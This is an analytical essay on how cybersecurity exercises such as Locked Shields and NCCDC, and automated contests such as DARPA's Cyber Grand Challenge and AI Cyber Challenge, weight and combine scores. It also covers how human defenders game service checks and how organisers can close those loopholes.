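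Connecting the legal, media and technical tasks would mean more work for the organisers. Mäses and colleagues note that it is much easier to write separate tasks on a common theme than to connect them properly. The task writers would have to plan together, and the judges would need to know what was happening in the game while they graded the answers.

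## Combining the categories into one total

Most exercises add up the category scores to find a winner, so organisers have to decide how many points in one category can make up for a loss in another. In Locked Shields, the two largest groups of points are for uptime, which covers availability and usability, and for attacks. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, the Locked Shields rule is that uptime should be worth at least as much as all the attacks combined, because otherwise a blue team could gain by taking its systems offline to protect them. The two groups had equal weight in 2022.

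If attacks and uptime carry equal weight, two extreme strategies finish roughly level. A team that unplugs everything loses all its uptime points but no attack points. A team that leaves everything running and never resists loses all its attack points but keeps most of its uptime points, because attacks on availability usually come last. A team that stops some attacks without harming its services beats both. If attacks weighed more than uptime, unplugging everything would beat doing nothing.

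Some student contests also satisfy the rule. In the north-eastern regional contest, services make up half the points a team can gain, and NECCDL caps the red team's deductions at the same amount. Under CyberForce Competition's *Overview, Rules, & Scoring* (2025), a team that went offline would risk 3,500 of its 10,000 points (2,000 for uptime and 1,500 for the volunteers' survey of its website) to protect the 1,500 that depend on external penetration tests.

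But the rule concerns totals, and defenders usually decide about one machine at a time. In 2018 the average service at Locked Shields earned about 14 points for perfect uptime. If an intrusion through such a service would lose the team a hypothetical 100 points, unplugging it for the whole game improves the expected score whenever the chance of the intrusion is above about 14%, regardless of how the totals compare.

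NCX's *Rules of Engagement*, written for a student exercise in which teams attack each other, applies the same idea to single events. A server delivers pieces of secret information to every team at random times. A team loses 150 points if it misses a delivery because its service is down, but at most 100 if a rival steals the information, so staying online is better even when theft is certain.

### Adding, multiplying and setting minimums

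Suppose three teams have the following scores for availability and security, where 1 is perfect. The last three columns show their totals under different rules.

| Team | Availability | Security | Added, equal weights | Added, security tripled | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked down | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.49 |
| Open | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.30 |

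The balanced team wins when all categories have equal weight. The locked-down team takes the lead once security counts more than twice as much, and at three times as much it wins by 3.1 to 2.8, although hardly anyone can use its systems.

Organisers can also give availability too much weight. If availability counts one and a half times as much as security, the open team beats the balanced one 1.8 to 1.75. The Locked Shields rule sets a lower limit on the weight of uptime but no upper limit, so organisers who follow it could still reward a team that keeps everything running and lets the attackers in.

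Multiplying the two scores keeps the balanced team first. Tripling the security score doesn't change the order, because it triples every team's total. To give security more weight, organisers have to raise it to a power. If they multiply availability by security cubed, the balanced team gets 0.24, the locked-down team 0.10 and the open team 0.03. The locked-down team wins only if the power is above 5.4.

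Multiplication also changes what a team should work on. Suppose a team scores 0.2 for availability and 0.8 for security, and has time to raise one of them by 0.1. If the organisers add the scores, it doesn't matter which. If they multiply, raising availability adds 0.08 to the total, while raising security adds only 0.02. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries, describes the same effect. Countries have more reason to improve their weakest areas when scores are multiplied, and those with low scores prefer addition.

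Some contests between attackers and defenders combine categories by multiplying them. CBS CTF multiplies the points for each service by its uptime, so a team whose service is up half the time keeps half of that service's points. The Cyber Grand Challenge was a US contest between programs that found and repaired software flaws without human help. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers multiplied the categories so that excelling at one would not be enough to win.

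Locked Shields has about ten categories, and multiplying all of them would be a mistake. One disastrous interview could wipe out most of a team's score for two days' work, and a team with a zero in any category would have no reason to continue. Scoring errors would also matter more. If a faulty script adds 0.05 to the locked-down team's availability, the team's summed score rises by less than 5%, but its multiplied score rises by half. Multiplication suits a few reliable measurements of things that are useless without each other, such as availability and security. Organisers could multiply those two and then add the points for legal work, media work and reports.

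A minimum is easier to explain. If every team needs at least 0.5 in both categories, only the balanced team qualifies. But a team with 0.49 for availability and perfect security would fail, while one with 0.5 for each would pass. A team far below the minimum may give up, and if passing is all that counts, a team above it has no reason to improve. Minimums make the most sense for certifying teams, or for services that people can't do without, such as the controls of a power station.

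Organisers can also report the categories separately. Mäses and colleagues compare three Locked Shields teams, T1, T2 and T3, with very similar totals. T2 contained more attacks than the other two but had much lower uptime, most likely because of its own defensive measures. A trainer who saw only the totals would not know to advise T2 to loosen its restrictions and the other two to tighten theirs.

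Separate scores don't determine a winner, though. Picking one requires deciding how much uptime a stopped attack is worth, and if the organisers don't decide, the teams will probably just add up the scores.

### What decided the order in 2024

Tammsoo gives the scores of four teams from Locked Shields 2024, along with the average of all 18 teams. The table below puts the three kinds of attack in one row, and its last column shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the four teams. "Special points" is a guess at what the column label "XP" means.

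| Category | F | H | J | P | Average | Range of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 16,368 | 14,908 | 15,634 | 16,463 | 15,420 | 1,555 |
| Usability | 9,120 | 8,411 | 9,752 | 10,371 | 8,667 | 1,960 |
| Attacks | −6,361 | −9,610 | −4,291 | −4,658 | −8,938 | 5,319 |
| Forensics | 6,210 | 8,406 | 7,989 | 8,518 | 7,608 | 2,308 |
| Situation reports | 8,846 | 7,628 | 10,297 | 9,197 | 8,904 | 2,669 |
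| Threat intelligence reports | 5,868 | 6,154 | 5,970 | 4,792 | 5,347 | 1,362 |
| Legal | 9,511 | 14,505 | 12,158 | 14,478 | 12,226 | 4,994 |
| Media | 4,789 | 4,667 | 4,851 | 4,667 | 5,192 | 184 |
| Reverts | −350 | 0 | 0 | −350 | −350 | 350 |
| Special points | 0 | 0 | 167 | −425 | −44 | 592 |
| Total | 54,003 | 55,069 | 62,527 | 63,053 | 54,246 | 9,050 |

(The categories in the average column add up to 54,032, not 54,246. The difference is too small to affect the comparisons here.)

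Team P beat team J by 526 points, and its legal score was 2,320 points higher than J's. Without the legal points, J would have led by 50,369 to 48,575. Team H finished 1,066 points ahead of team F, helped by the 4,994 more points its lawyers earned, even though H lost 3,249 more points to attacks and had worse availability and usability.

The average team earned 12,226 points for legal work and lost 8,938 to attacks. These figures aren't enough to show whether legal work mattered more than attacks, because a team chooses what to work on according to what it could still gain. An average team could have gained another 8,938 points by stopping every attack. How much it could have gained from better legal work depends on the maximum legal score, which Tammsoo doesn't report.

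Comparing the teams with each other is more useful. Team F would have gained more points from better legal work than from better protection. Matching H's legal score would have added 4,994 points, while cutting its attack losses to J's level, the lowest of the four, would have added 2,070. No other team outscored H in law, but H could have gained 5,319 points by matching J's attack losses. The scores don't show how much effort any of these improvements would have taken.

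### Why a category's spread matters

Availability earned the four teams more points than any other category, but it did little to separate them because they all did well at it. A category affects the ranking only if teams score differently in it. If every team had earned exactly 16,000 points for availability, leaving it out would not have changed the order.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, and gives all three equal weight. Suppose the three scores are unrelated and the variance (a measure of how widely scores are spread) is 7 for publications and 1 for each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the ratings, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but its own formula gives 11%, and the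 shares then add up to 100%.)

Scores that rise and fall together also count for more. If all three variances are equal but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two is much more closely related to the final rating than publications are. Something similar can happen in an exercise when one mistake affects several categories. If the red team's deletion of the system file from one of J's machines had also stopped a scored service, J would have lost availability points as well as usability points for the same fault.

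Organisers can measure the combined effect with what psychologists call the effective weight, which is the covariance between a category's points and the total, divided by the variance of the total. Covariance measures how far two sets of scores move together. For the four teams in the table, the effective weight is 39% for attacks, 20% for legal work and 4% for availability. It is −8% for threat intelligence reports, because P won with the lowest score for them. Paruolo and colleagues point out that effective weights are not true shares of the variation, since they can be negative. Organisers can still use them to quickly find a category that has much more or less influence than intended.

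Teams' availability scores may be close together because availability is worth so many points that every team protects it. If it were worth almost nothing, some teams would probably neglect it and the scores would spread out. A narrow spread therefore doesn't by itself mean that organisers should make availability worth fewer points. The points on offer influence what teams do, as in the multitask model of wages, while the spread shows which differences decided the ranking.

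For the same reason, rescaling every category to the same spread is a poor remedy. The four media scores lie within 184 points of each other. If organisers rescaled each category so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, H and P would get nothing for media work and J would get full marks, although their original scores differ by only about 4%.

NCX's scaling has a milder version of this problem. Challenges, defence and attack each count for a third of the result, and in each part the organisers divide a team's points by those of the best team. In the rules' own example, a team with 3,500 attack points gets 23 out of 33 when the best team has 5,000. Defence starts at 9,000 points and only goes down. A team with 8,000 defence points would get 31 out of 33 if the best team had 8,500. The gap to the best team is 10 points in attack and only 2 in defence, although the two parts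 have equal weight.

### How far the recalculation can be trusted

Changing one weight at a time shows which parts of the 2024 order were fragile.

| Change to the scoring | Order of the four teams |
|---|---|
| None | P, J, H, F |
| Legal work left out | J, P, F, H |
| Attack penalties doubled | P, J, F, H |
| Availability doubled | P, J, F, H |
| Situation reports doubled | J, P, F, H |
| Media work doubled | P, J, H, F |

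J and P stay ahead of F and H throughout. In the technical categories, J earned about 29,300 points after deductions and P about 29,900, compared with 25,000 for F and 22,100 for H. In the remaining categories (reports, legal and media work), J, P and H finished within 322 points of each other. The technical results therefore put J and P on top, which is reassuring for an exercise that usually gives technical tasks 65–75% of the weight.

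The order within each pair is much less secure. J would have beaten P if legal work had been worth 23% less. F would have beaten H if legal work had been worth 22% less, or if the attack penalties had been a third higher.

A small difference in marking could have changed the winner. H earned 14,505 points for legal work, so the maximum legal score was at least that high. If judges used the 12-point scale, half a grade was worth at least 1/24 of 14,505, or 604 points. If P's legal answers had received half a grade less on average, J would have won.

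These sums cover only the four of the 18 teams that agreed to interviews. All four scored below average for media work, while the other 14 averaged about 5,320 points, so media scores must have varied more across the whole field than among these four. The sums also hold the teams' behaviour fixed, but if legal work had been worth less, P might have brought fewer lawyers and more technicians and still have won. The sums can therefore show that the ranking depended on the weights, but not who would have won under other weights. The 2025 redesign may also have changed the proportions.

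With margins this small, it would be more honest to announce groups of teams than exact places. SecurityWeek named the three highest-scoring teams of 2026 "in no particular order", but others published exact places. LMT, a company with seven employees on the winning team, put Latvia and Singapore first in *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026). In *Spain achieves its strategic objectives in the ‘Locked Shields 2026’ exercise* (2026), the Spanish defence staff (EMAD) announced that its own team had placed twelfth. For people to take the groups seriously, organisers would have to either stop giving teams a total or publish the margin of error with it.

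### Testing the weights before an exercise

Organisers can find many of these problems in advance with a spreadsheet. The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge looked for strategies that would score well without improving computer defence, and revised their scoring several times as a result. Price and colleagues recommend imagining entrants that do nothing, only defend, only attack, or do a balanced mixture. For an exercise like Locked Shields, the test could go as follows.

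1. **Invent some teams and score them.** Include one that unplugs everything, one that changes nothing, one that concentrates on written work and one that defends sensibly. Estimate each team's result in every category and add up the points. If the sensible team doesn't win, change the weights or the way of combining them.

2. **Compare single events.** Work out how many points a team loses for an hour of downtime on an important service and on a minor one, for a stolen database, for a revert and for a late report. People who do this work for a living should be able to say whether they would accept those exchanges. A list of percentages won't tell them, because it hides how many points each event involves.

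3. **Apply the new weights to last year's results.** Calculate the effective weight of each category. If one has far more influence than intended, find out why before changing it. The teams may really differ in ability, or one panel of judges may use more of the grading scale than another.

4. **Change each weight by a quarter, up and down.** Note which places in the ranking move. Where they do, the organisers can treat the teams as tied or decide in advance which category breaks a tie.

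5. **Ask an experienced team to find the easiest points.** Do this at the rehearsal, with the proposed scoring in full view. The players know which tasks take little effort, and the organisers can only guess at this.

The 2024 figures show why the first step should include a team that concentrates on written work. Suppose such a team matches the best of the four in forensics, reports, legal and media work, which gives it 44,325 points, and has average availability and usability. It could lose about 14,400 points to attacks, 61% more than the average team, and still reach an average total. If the organisers doubled the attack penalties, it would lose 28,800 points and finish about 5,400 below the new average. They would then have to decide whether a team with excellent reports and a badly damaged network deserves to finish in the middle of the table.

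## How defenders game the score and how organisers respond

Carefully chosen weights help only if teams earn their points by defending the network. A blue team that works out how a service check operates may be able to pass it even when ordinary users can't use the service. *Request for a Surveillance Tower* (Maeng and Pihelgas, 2023) gives the fullest account of such gaming, drawing on Locked Shields and South Korea's 2018 Cyber Conflict Exercise. Some of its examples are real, and others are hypothetical cases that Maeng and Pihelgas devised.

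### Recognising the scorer

An ordinary monitoring program is easy to recognise because it contacts a server from the same address at exact intervals and gives its name in each request. Pihelgas shows one requesting a web page at 06:39:58, 06:40:58 and 06:41:58, each time as "check_http". A team that spots this can set its firewall to admit only that address. The scoring program then records perfect availability, although neither customers nor the red team can connect. Defenders learn to aim for a good monitoring result, even if it means blocking everyone else.

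At Locked Shields in 2024, user checks meant that a team blocking outsiders risked more points than it could save, at least if it couldn't also recognise the simulated users. Going by Tammsoo's averages, blocking outsiders could have saved a team at most about 5,400 points, because simulated users would still have let in the client-side attacks, and it would have put 8,667 usability points at risk. Without user checks, the team would have risked only a penalty for gaming the score.

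To disguise its checks, the 2018 Locked Shields scorer changed its public addresses every five to ten minutes and identified itself as the Firefox browser. Each address change interrupted the checks for seven or eight seconds and could have left the scorer without a connection, so the program tested its connections afterwards and returned to fixed addresses if they failed. At each change it also picked a new interval of 40 to 55 seconds between checks, which stayed the same until the next change. A defender could therefore still search the logs for an address that requested the same page between 5 and 15 times at a steady rhythm and then disappeared.

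A team that recognises the checks can also open its service only when one is due. If at least 40 seconds always pass between checks, the team can close the service for 40 seconds after each one. With an average interval of 47.5 seconds, the service would be closed 84% of the time and still pass every check. Checks at completely random moments would prevent this, because the next one might come a second after the last. But some teams would then get more checks than others, and Pihelgas wanted every team to get the same number. The organisers could avoid this by using one random schedule for all teams.

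A more thorough remedy is to give the scorer, the simulated users and the red team random addresses from one large pool, so that no firewall rule can separate them by address. At the 2019 edition of the South Korean exercise, the organisers needed only one virtual machine, with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, to run 500 addresses, although the method requires looser security settings on the virtual network. Sharing addresses also makes the exercise less realistic, because real defenders often block an address that has just attacked them, and doing so in the exercise might block a simulated user or a service check.

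Some checks use a small program on the team's own machines that tries to reach sites on the simulated internet, to test whether staff could still browse. If the program stores its list of sites, a team can find the list, allow those sites and block all the others. Organisers can make this harder by preparing many sites and changing them often.

### Fake services and copied websites

Pihelgas reports that some Locked Shields teams used netcat and Portspoof, programs that can answer on a port where no real service is running. If a team fakes a mail server this way, a check that only tests whether the port is open will succeed, even though employees can't send mail through it.

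Other teams replaced a whole website with static copies of its pages. The copies look right, but visitors can't log in, search or order anything. The red team can't attack the database through the site either, because the site is no longer connected to it. Maeng and Pihelgas say this happened in several editions of Locked Shields. Both tricks teach defenders to think about how a service looks from outside and to forget the work people do with it.

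The scripted purchase described earlier detects a static copy of the shop, because a static copy can't record an order. But a faulty script can also fail a shop that works. If it wrongly failed 1% of the checks on a shop with a weight of 1,000, the team would lose 67 points under the 2018 formula. This would hardly affect the ranking if it happened to every team. It would be worse if the script failed only for the one team that had added an extra login step, because that team would lose points for improving its security.

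More thorough checks make a service harder to fake. If a check logs in as a random customer, buys a random product and looks for the order an hour later, a fake shop needs accounts, a catalogue and a database to pass, and building those is more work than running the real shop.

### Removing functions that nobody tests

NCCDC's 2026 rules bar students from using scripts or tools that deliberately break the expected functions of their own systems. In one of the rules' two examples, a team sets every Linux user's shell, the program that accepts typed commands after login, to /bin/false, which exits immediately. A check that only tests whether the server accepts a password may still succeed, but an administrator who logs in can't do anything.

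In the second example, the team cuts every outgoing connection after 30 seconds. This interrupts an intruder who is controlling the machine remotely but leaves short service checks unaffected. It also prevents long downloads, so at 100 megabits per second, no file larger than about 375 megabytes would arrive.

Switching off some functions causes no trouble until after the contest. Attackers often use a machine's task scheduler to restart their programs, so a team may disable it. The scheduler also runs backups, renews security certificates and clears out old logs, and a company might not notice the loss for weeks. A team that gains points this way gets used to disabling functions nobody is checking, without asking who needs them.

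Maeng and Pihelgas describe two subtler ways defenders could game the score. Defenders could block every request containing words that attackers use in commands, such as "select", "union" or "cat". The simulated users might never type these words, but a real customer asking about cat food would be blocked. Defenders could also make a server wait 20 seconds before each reply. If the service check allows 30 seconds and the red team's tool times out before the reply arrives, the defenders pass the check and avoid the attack, but a customer who opens six pages waits two minutes. Maeng and Pihelgas knew of no exercise that scored response time. Organisers could score it, with an allowance for ordinary network delays.

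User checks can find many of these faults if the volunteers do an administrator's work as well as a customer's, such as installing an update, reading a log or restarting a service. Volunteers are scarce, so organisers can also build dependencies into the network that expose faults without anyone having to suspect a team or inspect its systems. If the web shop has to look up its database by name, a team that disables name lookups will take down its own shop and fail the next check. If a busy service keeps writing logs, a team that has switched off the scheduler will eventually have a full disk.

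Dependencies take a lot of design work, though, and they increase the penalty for honest mistakes. If three services need the same database, an hour without it means an hour of lost uptime for all four. Availability may then account for more of the difference between teams' scores than the organisers intended.

### Hiding the evidence of a break-in

Defenders can also interfere with flags, the red team's proof of a theft. At the 2018 Cyber Conflict Exercise, one team altered "cat", the Linux command that displays a file, so that the red team couldn't print the flag. Another team set its intrusion prevention system to block outgoing traffic that contained a flag. In an older contest at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a team deleted the command that removes files, so the scoring program could no longer replace old flags with new ones.

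The first two tricks protected the marker but not the customer records, so an intruder could have taken the records and the organisers would have had no record of a theft. The organisers found out during play only because the red team investigated. In the first case, the attackers could run any command except "cat", which made them suspicious, and they reported it.

Organisers can accept other proof, such as a screenshot or a program that the attacker runs on the machine. They can also make the flags look like the surrounding data, so that any filter that blocks the flags must also block the customer records, which would make it a genuine defence against theft. Both alternatives take attackers and judges more time than comparing two pieces of text.

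### Reverting or replacing machines instead of investigating them

Organisers can easily deduct points for reverting a machine to a saved state if they do the reverting themselves. But a team that can save and restore its own machines might restore them automatically, every hour or whenever an alarm sounds. Service checks would nearly always reach a clean, working machine, but users would lose the morning's emails and orders, and the defenders would never practise investigating attacks.

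Organisers can close this gap by letting records accumulate during the game. Suppose simulated customers place an order every five minutes and later ask about a random earlier order. After six hours the shop should hold 72 orders. If the team resets the machine to its original state every hour, at most 12 remain, so at least five in six of these checks will fail. A team that restores the orders from a separate backup will pass, and should, because a company that did the same could safely rebuild its machines. The organisers have to generate believable orders for every team and keep their own list of them.

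A team could also avoid investigating from the start by replacing the mail or web server it is given with a clean one it has prepared. The checks would record a short outage and then good availability, but users might lose old messages or a function the company had added for them. The team would be practising with a system it already knows, whereas a new administrator usually has to take over one somebody else built.

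NCCDC forbids students to move scored services without permission and also restricts their use of scripts they have written themselves. They must publish these scripts at least three months before using them, declare them to the organisers, stop changing them, and agree to share the links with the other teams in the contest. This makes writing clever scripts less of an advantage, since rivals can copy them.

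Organisers can discourage teams from replacing servers, without banning it, by planting evidence on the original machines. If an inject at noon requires teams to explain how an earlier intruder got into the mail server, a team that wiped the server at nine can answer only if it copied the disk first, as a careful investigator would have. Organisers can also plant flaws in the company's own application, which the team has to move to any new server.

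### Why closing a gap works better than banning a trick

A ban only works if the organisers notice the trick and can prove it. Maeng and Pihelgas explain that proof is difficult because a strange fault may be the work of the defenders, the attackers or the organisers themselves. To find out who caused it, the organisers would have to restore every system involved to its state at the suspicious moment and have all the teams repeat what they did. Doing this during play would take the systems away from the defenders, and there is little time to do it afterwards before the results are due.

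Suppose a trick gains a team 500 points, and a team caught using it forfeits them and loses another 2,000. The trick still gains points on average if the organisers catch fewer than 20% of cases. If they catch only one case in twenty, the extra penalty has to exceed 9,500 points to make the trick lose points on average, which is more than the average team's usability score in 2024. A penalty that large would ruin the score of a team the organisers accused by mistake. A check that defeats the trick removes the gain for every team, and the organisers don't have to establish what the defenders intended.

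NCCDC's rules show how hard it is to write a rule about intent. Officials may penalise or disqualify anyone who changes a system "with or without intent, in order to mislead the scoring engine". This contradicts itself, since nobody can act in order to mislead without intending to. The officials presumably want to punish misleading setups without having to prove a motive, but a student who makes an innocent mistake can't tell whether the rule applies.

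Bans also leave room for variations on the banned tactic. The ban on breaking functions covers "scripts, executables, or tools", so a student might argue that typing the same command by hand is allowed. The organisers can improve the wording, but only in response to tricks they have already heard about.

Some bans are still necessary, because no service check can stop a coach from phoning in advice or a team from attacking the scoring server. A general ban also lets organisers deal with a new trick during an event, before they have time to write a better check. Where possible, though, it is simpler to let the scoring penalise teams automatically. For example, NCCDC holds students responsible if their defences block a service check, so a team whose firewall is too strict loses the points without a hearing.

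### Telling hardening from gaming

Good administrators routinely remove things attackers could use. This is called hardening, and organisers don't want to punish it. They can distinguish it from gaming by asking whether a competent operator would make the same change on a similar system in a real organisation, and whether everything else still works for users, administrators and people investigating an incident. A change is legitimate only if the answer to both questions is yes.

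| Change | Would a competent operator do it? | Does everything else still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off printing on a server that never prints | Yes | Yes |
| Block logins for accounts that only programs use | Yes | Yes |
| Block logins for everyone | No | No |
| Turn off IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses | Only if nobody needs it | Only if nobody needs it |
| Run fake services beside the real ones to confuse attackers | Sometimes | Yes |
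| Run fake services in place of the real ones | No | No |

Whether defenders should turn off IPv6 depends on the network. Locked Shields checked services over IPv6 in 2018, so a team that turned it off would have failed those checks, but turning it off would be sensible in an office where nobody uses IPv6.

Maeng and Pihelgas discuss a harder case. Web pages label the information they send to a server. A shop's search form might send the customer's words under the label "q". If the program behind the form has a flaw, the red team can write a script that sends malicious text under "q" to every team's shop. A blue team can defeat the script by changing the label to "x7" throughout the program. Customers using the site won't notice the change, but the flaw is still there.

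A competent operator might rename the parameter for an hour to stop an automated attack while a colleague writes a proper repair. They wouldn't rely on it permanently, because a human attacker can read the new name from the page and continue. Renaming could also break old bookmarks or a partner's software that still sends "q", so the team would have to test for those.

If the red team investigates failed scripts and retries the attacks by hand, defenders keep their points only for as long as the renaming would hold off a real attacker, and the scoring needs no special rule. The manual work takes time that the red team could otherwise spend on new attacks.

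Experts will sometimes disagree about what a competent operator would do, but they can discuss that question openly before the event, which they can't do with a student's motives.

### What to tell the teams about the checks

When a check fails, the cause may be an attack, the team's own mistake or a fault in the organisers' equipment. A team that understands the check can find the cause sooner, but it can also build a more convincing fake service. Maeng and Pihelgas conclude that organisers should hide how the checks run but be open about the results.

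Organisers could publish the functions that have to work, the points for each and the error message for every failure. Pihelgas's system records messages such as "No route to host", which would direct a team to its network settings. The organisers would keep the scorer's addresses, accounts and timetable secret. A team that knows the exact second of a check can look up that second in its own log and find the scorer's address. Rounding the published times to the nearest five minutes would make this much harder and would hardly delay repairs.

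Defenders can also learn which functions are vulnerable if organisers check only the ones that the red team plans to attack. On a website with 20 functions, four of them vulnerable, a team could then ignore the other 16. Checking all 20 each time would reveal nothing, but it would take five times as much traffic and might overload the site. Organisers could instead check four random functions each round, which would need no extra traffic, but they would take five rounds on average to detect a broken function.

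Keeping the rules themselves vague is harder to justify. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* describes a trade-off between specific rules, which make comparisons between teams more objective, and general rules, which let organisers handle surprises. The special points at Locked Shields provide this flexibility, but a team that loses points under an unwritten rule may learn only that the organisers disliked something. Tallinn University of Technology (2024) says that organisers score most aspects of the exercise to give teams feedback, and an unexplained penalty gives them very little.

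Organisers could publish the two questions about hardening before the exercise and describe every penalised trick after it. Next year's teams would also read the descriptions, so the organisers would first have to close the loopholes that the tricks exploited.

### Whether finding loopholes is a skill worth rewarding

One argument for gaming the score is that it is a security skill. Attackers succeed by finding what designers overlooked, and a student who identifies the scorer among thousands of log entries has done respectable traffic analysis. Maeng and Pihelgas accept part of this argument, since they regard blue teams as testers of the organisers' technical skills.

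Most of the skill in exploiting a loophole in the scoring is in finding it, and using it gets in the way of the training. A team whose firewall admits only the scorer has few attacks left to practise on. It also ranks above a team that let its customers in and had to defend itself. Professional penetration testers look for holes too, but their clients pay them to report what they find.

Organisers can do the same by awarding points for reported loopholes. In the earlier example, a team that cares only about points should use a 500-point trick unless the organisers are more than 20% likely to catch it. If reporting the trick earns 200 points, the threshold falls to 12%. Rehearsals are the best time to offer such rewards, because no ranking is at stake and the organisers can still fix the checks.

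### How common gaming is

Nobody seems to have published a rate of gaming for any of these exercises. Pihelgas writes of "some teams", and the later paper with Maeng mentions several editions of Locked Shields and two incidents in South Korea, without saying how many teams or services were involved. NCCDC's examples suggest that its officials had come across such tricks, but don't show how often. The special points at Locked Shields can't be used to work out a rate either, because they combine penalties with compensation for technical faults, and because teams that successfully game the score aren't penalised.

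In 2019 Pihelgas planned to look for gaming by comparing the availability results with the red team's reports, a comparison the organisers still had to make by hand. If the attackers repeatedly can't reach a service while the scorer finds it working, the defenders may be letting only the scorer through. They may also have blocked the attackers legitimately, so somebody would have to look at the firewall to tell which.

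Random inspections would give a more direct estimate of how many services are fake. If experts examine 60 services chosen at random from all the teams and find no fakes, the organisers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the services are fake.

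## What software defenders do when they are scored

Researchers can test how scoring affects software defenders by running the same program on the same network many times and changing only the points, which nobody can do with the people in Locked Shields. Contests between machines are less controlled, but organisers and competitors have published unusually complete records of them.

### When waiting scored better than patching

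In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven systems attacked each other's network services and defended their own without human help for 96 rounds, or about nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. For each service in each round, a system earned

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

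Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, describe its three terms. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a service lost functions or used too much memory or processing time. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose towards 2 as the system broke into more of its rivals' copies of the service.

A system that attacked nobody therefore earned 200 points for a healthy service, or 100 if someone had broken into it. If it patched a service, it earned nothing for that service for one round, during which its rivals could study the new version. The organisers wanted to discourage frequent patching and to imitate the cost of downtime in a real company.

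Suppose a system has a perfect patch ready. If it installs the patch immediately, it loses 200 points. If it waits until somebody breaks in, it loses 100 points in that round and 200 in the next, when it installs the patch. A system that waits loses nothing if no attack succeeds, so patching in advance is better only if the chance of a successful attack is above two thirds. In the final, attackers broke into 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. A system that waited would have lost about 73 points per service on average, compared with 200 for patching in advance. Even a system that took six rounds to notice a break-in would have done slightly better by waiting.

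The finalists differed in when they replaced services with patched versions. One generally did so only after signs of a break-in, which was close to the best strategy. But its designers had removed some logic at the last minute, so it never replaced a service twice, even if its own patch had made the service useless. Another replaced all but three of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them. It restored the original when a patched service performed badly, and sometimes discarded a good patch because a different service was overloading the machine. Several teams lost points by patching services that nobody broke into.

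fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the published data to calculate what a system that did nothing at all would have scored. It would have earned 258,500 points and taken third place, with a prize of $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, earned 270,042 points, only 4.5% more, and was itself idle for about the last 30 rounds. Over those rounds it scored 133 points less than the do-nothing system would have, so its whole lead came from earlier in the game. The do-nothing score may be too high, because some attacks may have failed only against patched services.

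The qualifying event used the same three terms but scored security differently. The organisers ran their own attacks against every service, and a system got zero for any service it left unpatched. In the final, only attacks by rivals counted, and doing nothing earned 45% of the maximum score. Multiplying the terms was meant to prevent one-sided strategies, but it couldn't make patching worthwhile when attacks were so rare.

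This calculation applies to people too, since it depends only on the points and the chance of an attack. Locked Shields is closer to the qualifying event, because its attackers know the vulnerabilities and try them against every team. Its players therefore have more reason to patch early. A real company also has more reason to patch early than the finalists did, because it may lose its customers' records in the first break-in. Patching in advance would have been the better choice in the final too if the first successful attack on a service had lost a system more than about 620 points instead of 100.

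The availability rule affected what kind of patches the systems used. A patched service could use up to 5% more memory or processing time without penalty, but beyond that its score fell quickly. The organisers hoped this would favour precise repairs over general protections, which hide flaws and tend to need more resources. The test programs were so small that even a tiny repair could look like a large increase, so the organisers had padded them with a useless document and a useless calculation. Teams discovered the padding during testing and removed it, which let them add general protections while losing few or no points.

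The organisers had not said exactly what they measured, partly to prevent gaming. Price and colleagues now regret this, because some teams misjudged how their patches would affect performance. Most teams also avoided network filters, which could have blocked attacks without changing the service. Some said afterwards that they could not predict the penalty for slowing the traffic. People had written these strategies in advance, so the mistakes are also evidence of how human designers respond to an unclear score.

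### Finding flaws, repairing them and being right

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, gave repairs much more weight. In the August 2025 final, seven systems that combined language models with conventional bug-hunting tools spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in real open-source software and trying to repair them. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, and the systems did not attack each other. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the point values.

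| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A working repair | 6 | 3 |
| Proof of a flaw, such as an input that crashes the program | 2 | 1 |
| A correct verdict on somebody else's report of a flaw | 1 | 0.5 |
| A bundle that correctly links these for one flaw | Up to 7 | Depends on when the parts arrived |

An incorrect bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have earned. DARPA then multiplied a system's points for each software project by

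1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were right. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. One that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the final, explain that the weights reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

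The penalty for a single mistake was small. Suppose a system has made ten submissions on a project, eight of them right, and has 40 points before the multiplier. Another wrong patch would lose it about 0.16 points, while a right one submitted immediately would gain it about 6, so it should submit any patch with more than a 3% chance of being right. If it had eight right and eight wrong submissions instead, the threshold would rise to 9%.

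Most teams were more careful than this. All seven submitted proofs of flaws as soon as they had them, since duplicate proofs did not reduce accuracy. Because duplicate patches did reduce it, four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover every flaw they had proved. Three systems could also patch a suspected flaw without proof, but they delayed submitting these patches. Theori's waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain's until half the time had gone, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline.

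Shellphish's system waited at least an hour before submitting patches, to see whether one patch would fix several flaws. If a project were open for 12 hours (an invented figure), an hour's delay would take 0.25 points off the six available for each repair. In the example above, the delay would raise the score only if it prevented more than 1.5 wrong patches for every right one. All of Shellphish's patches were right and it had the smallest accuracy penalty, but it finished fifth. Technical faults also hurt its performance, so the result doesn't prove that it was too cautious.

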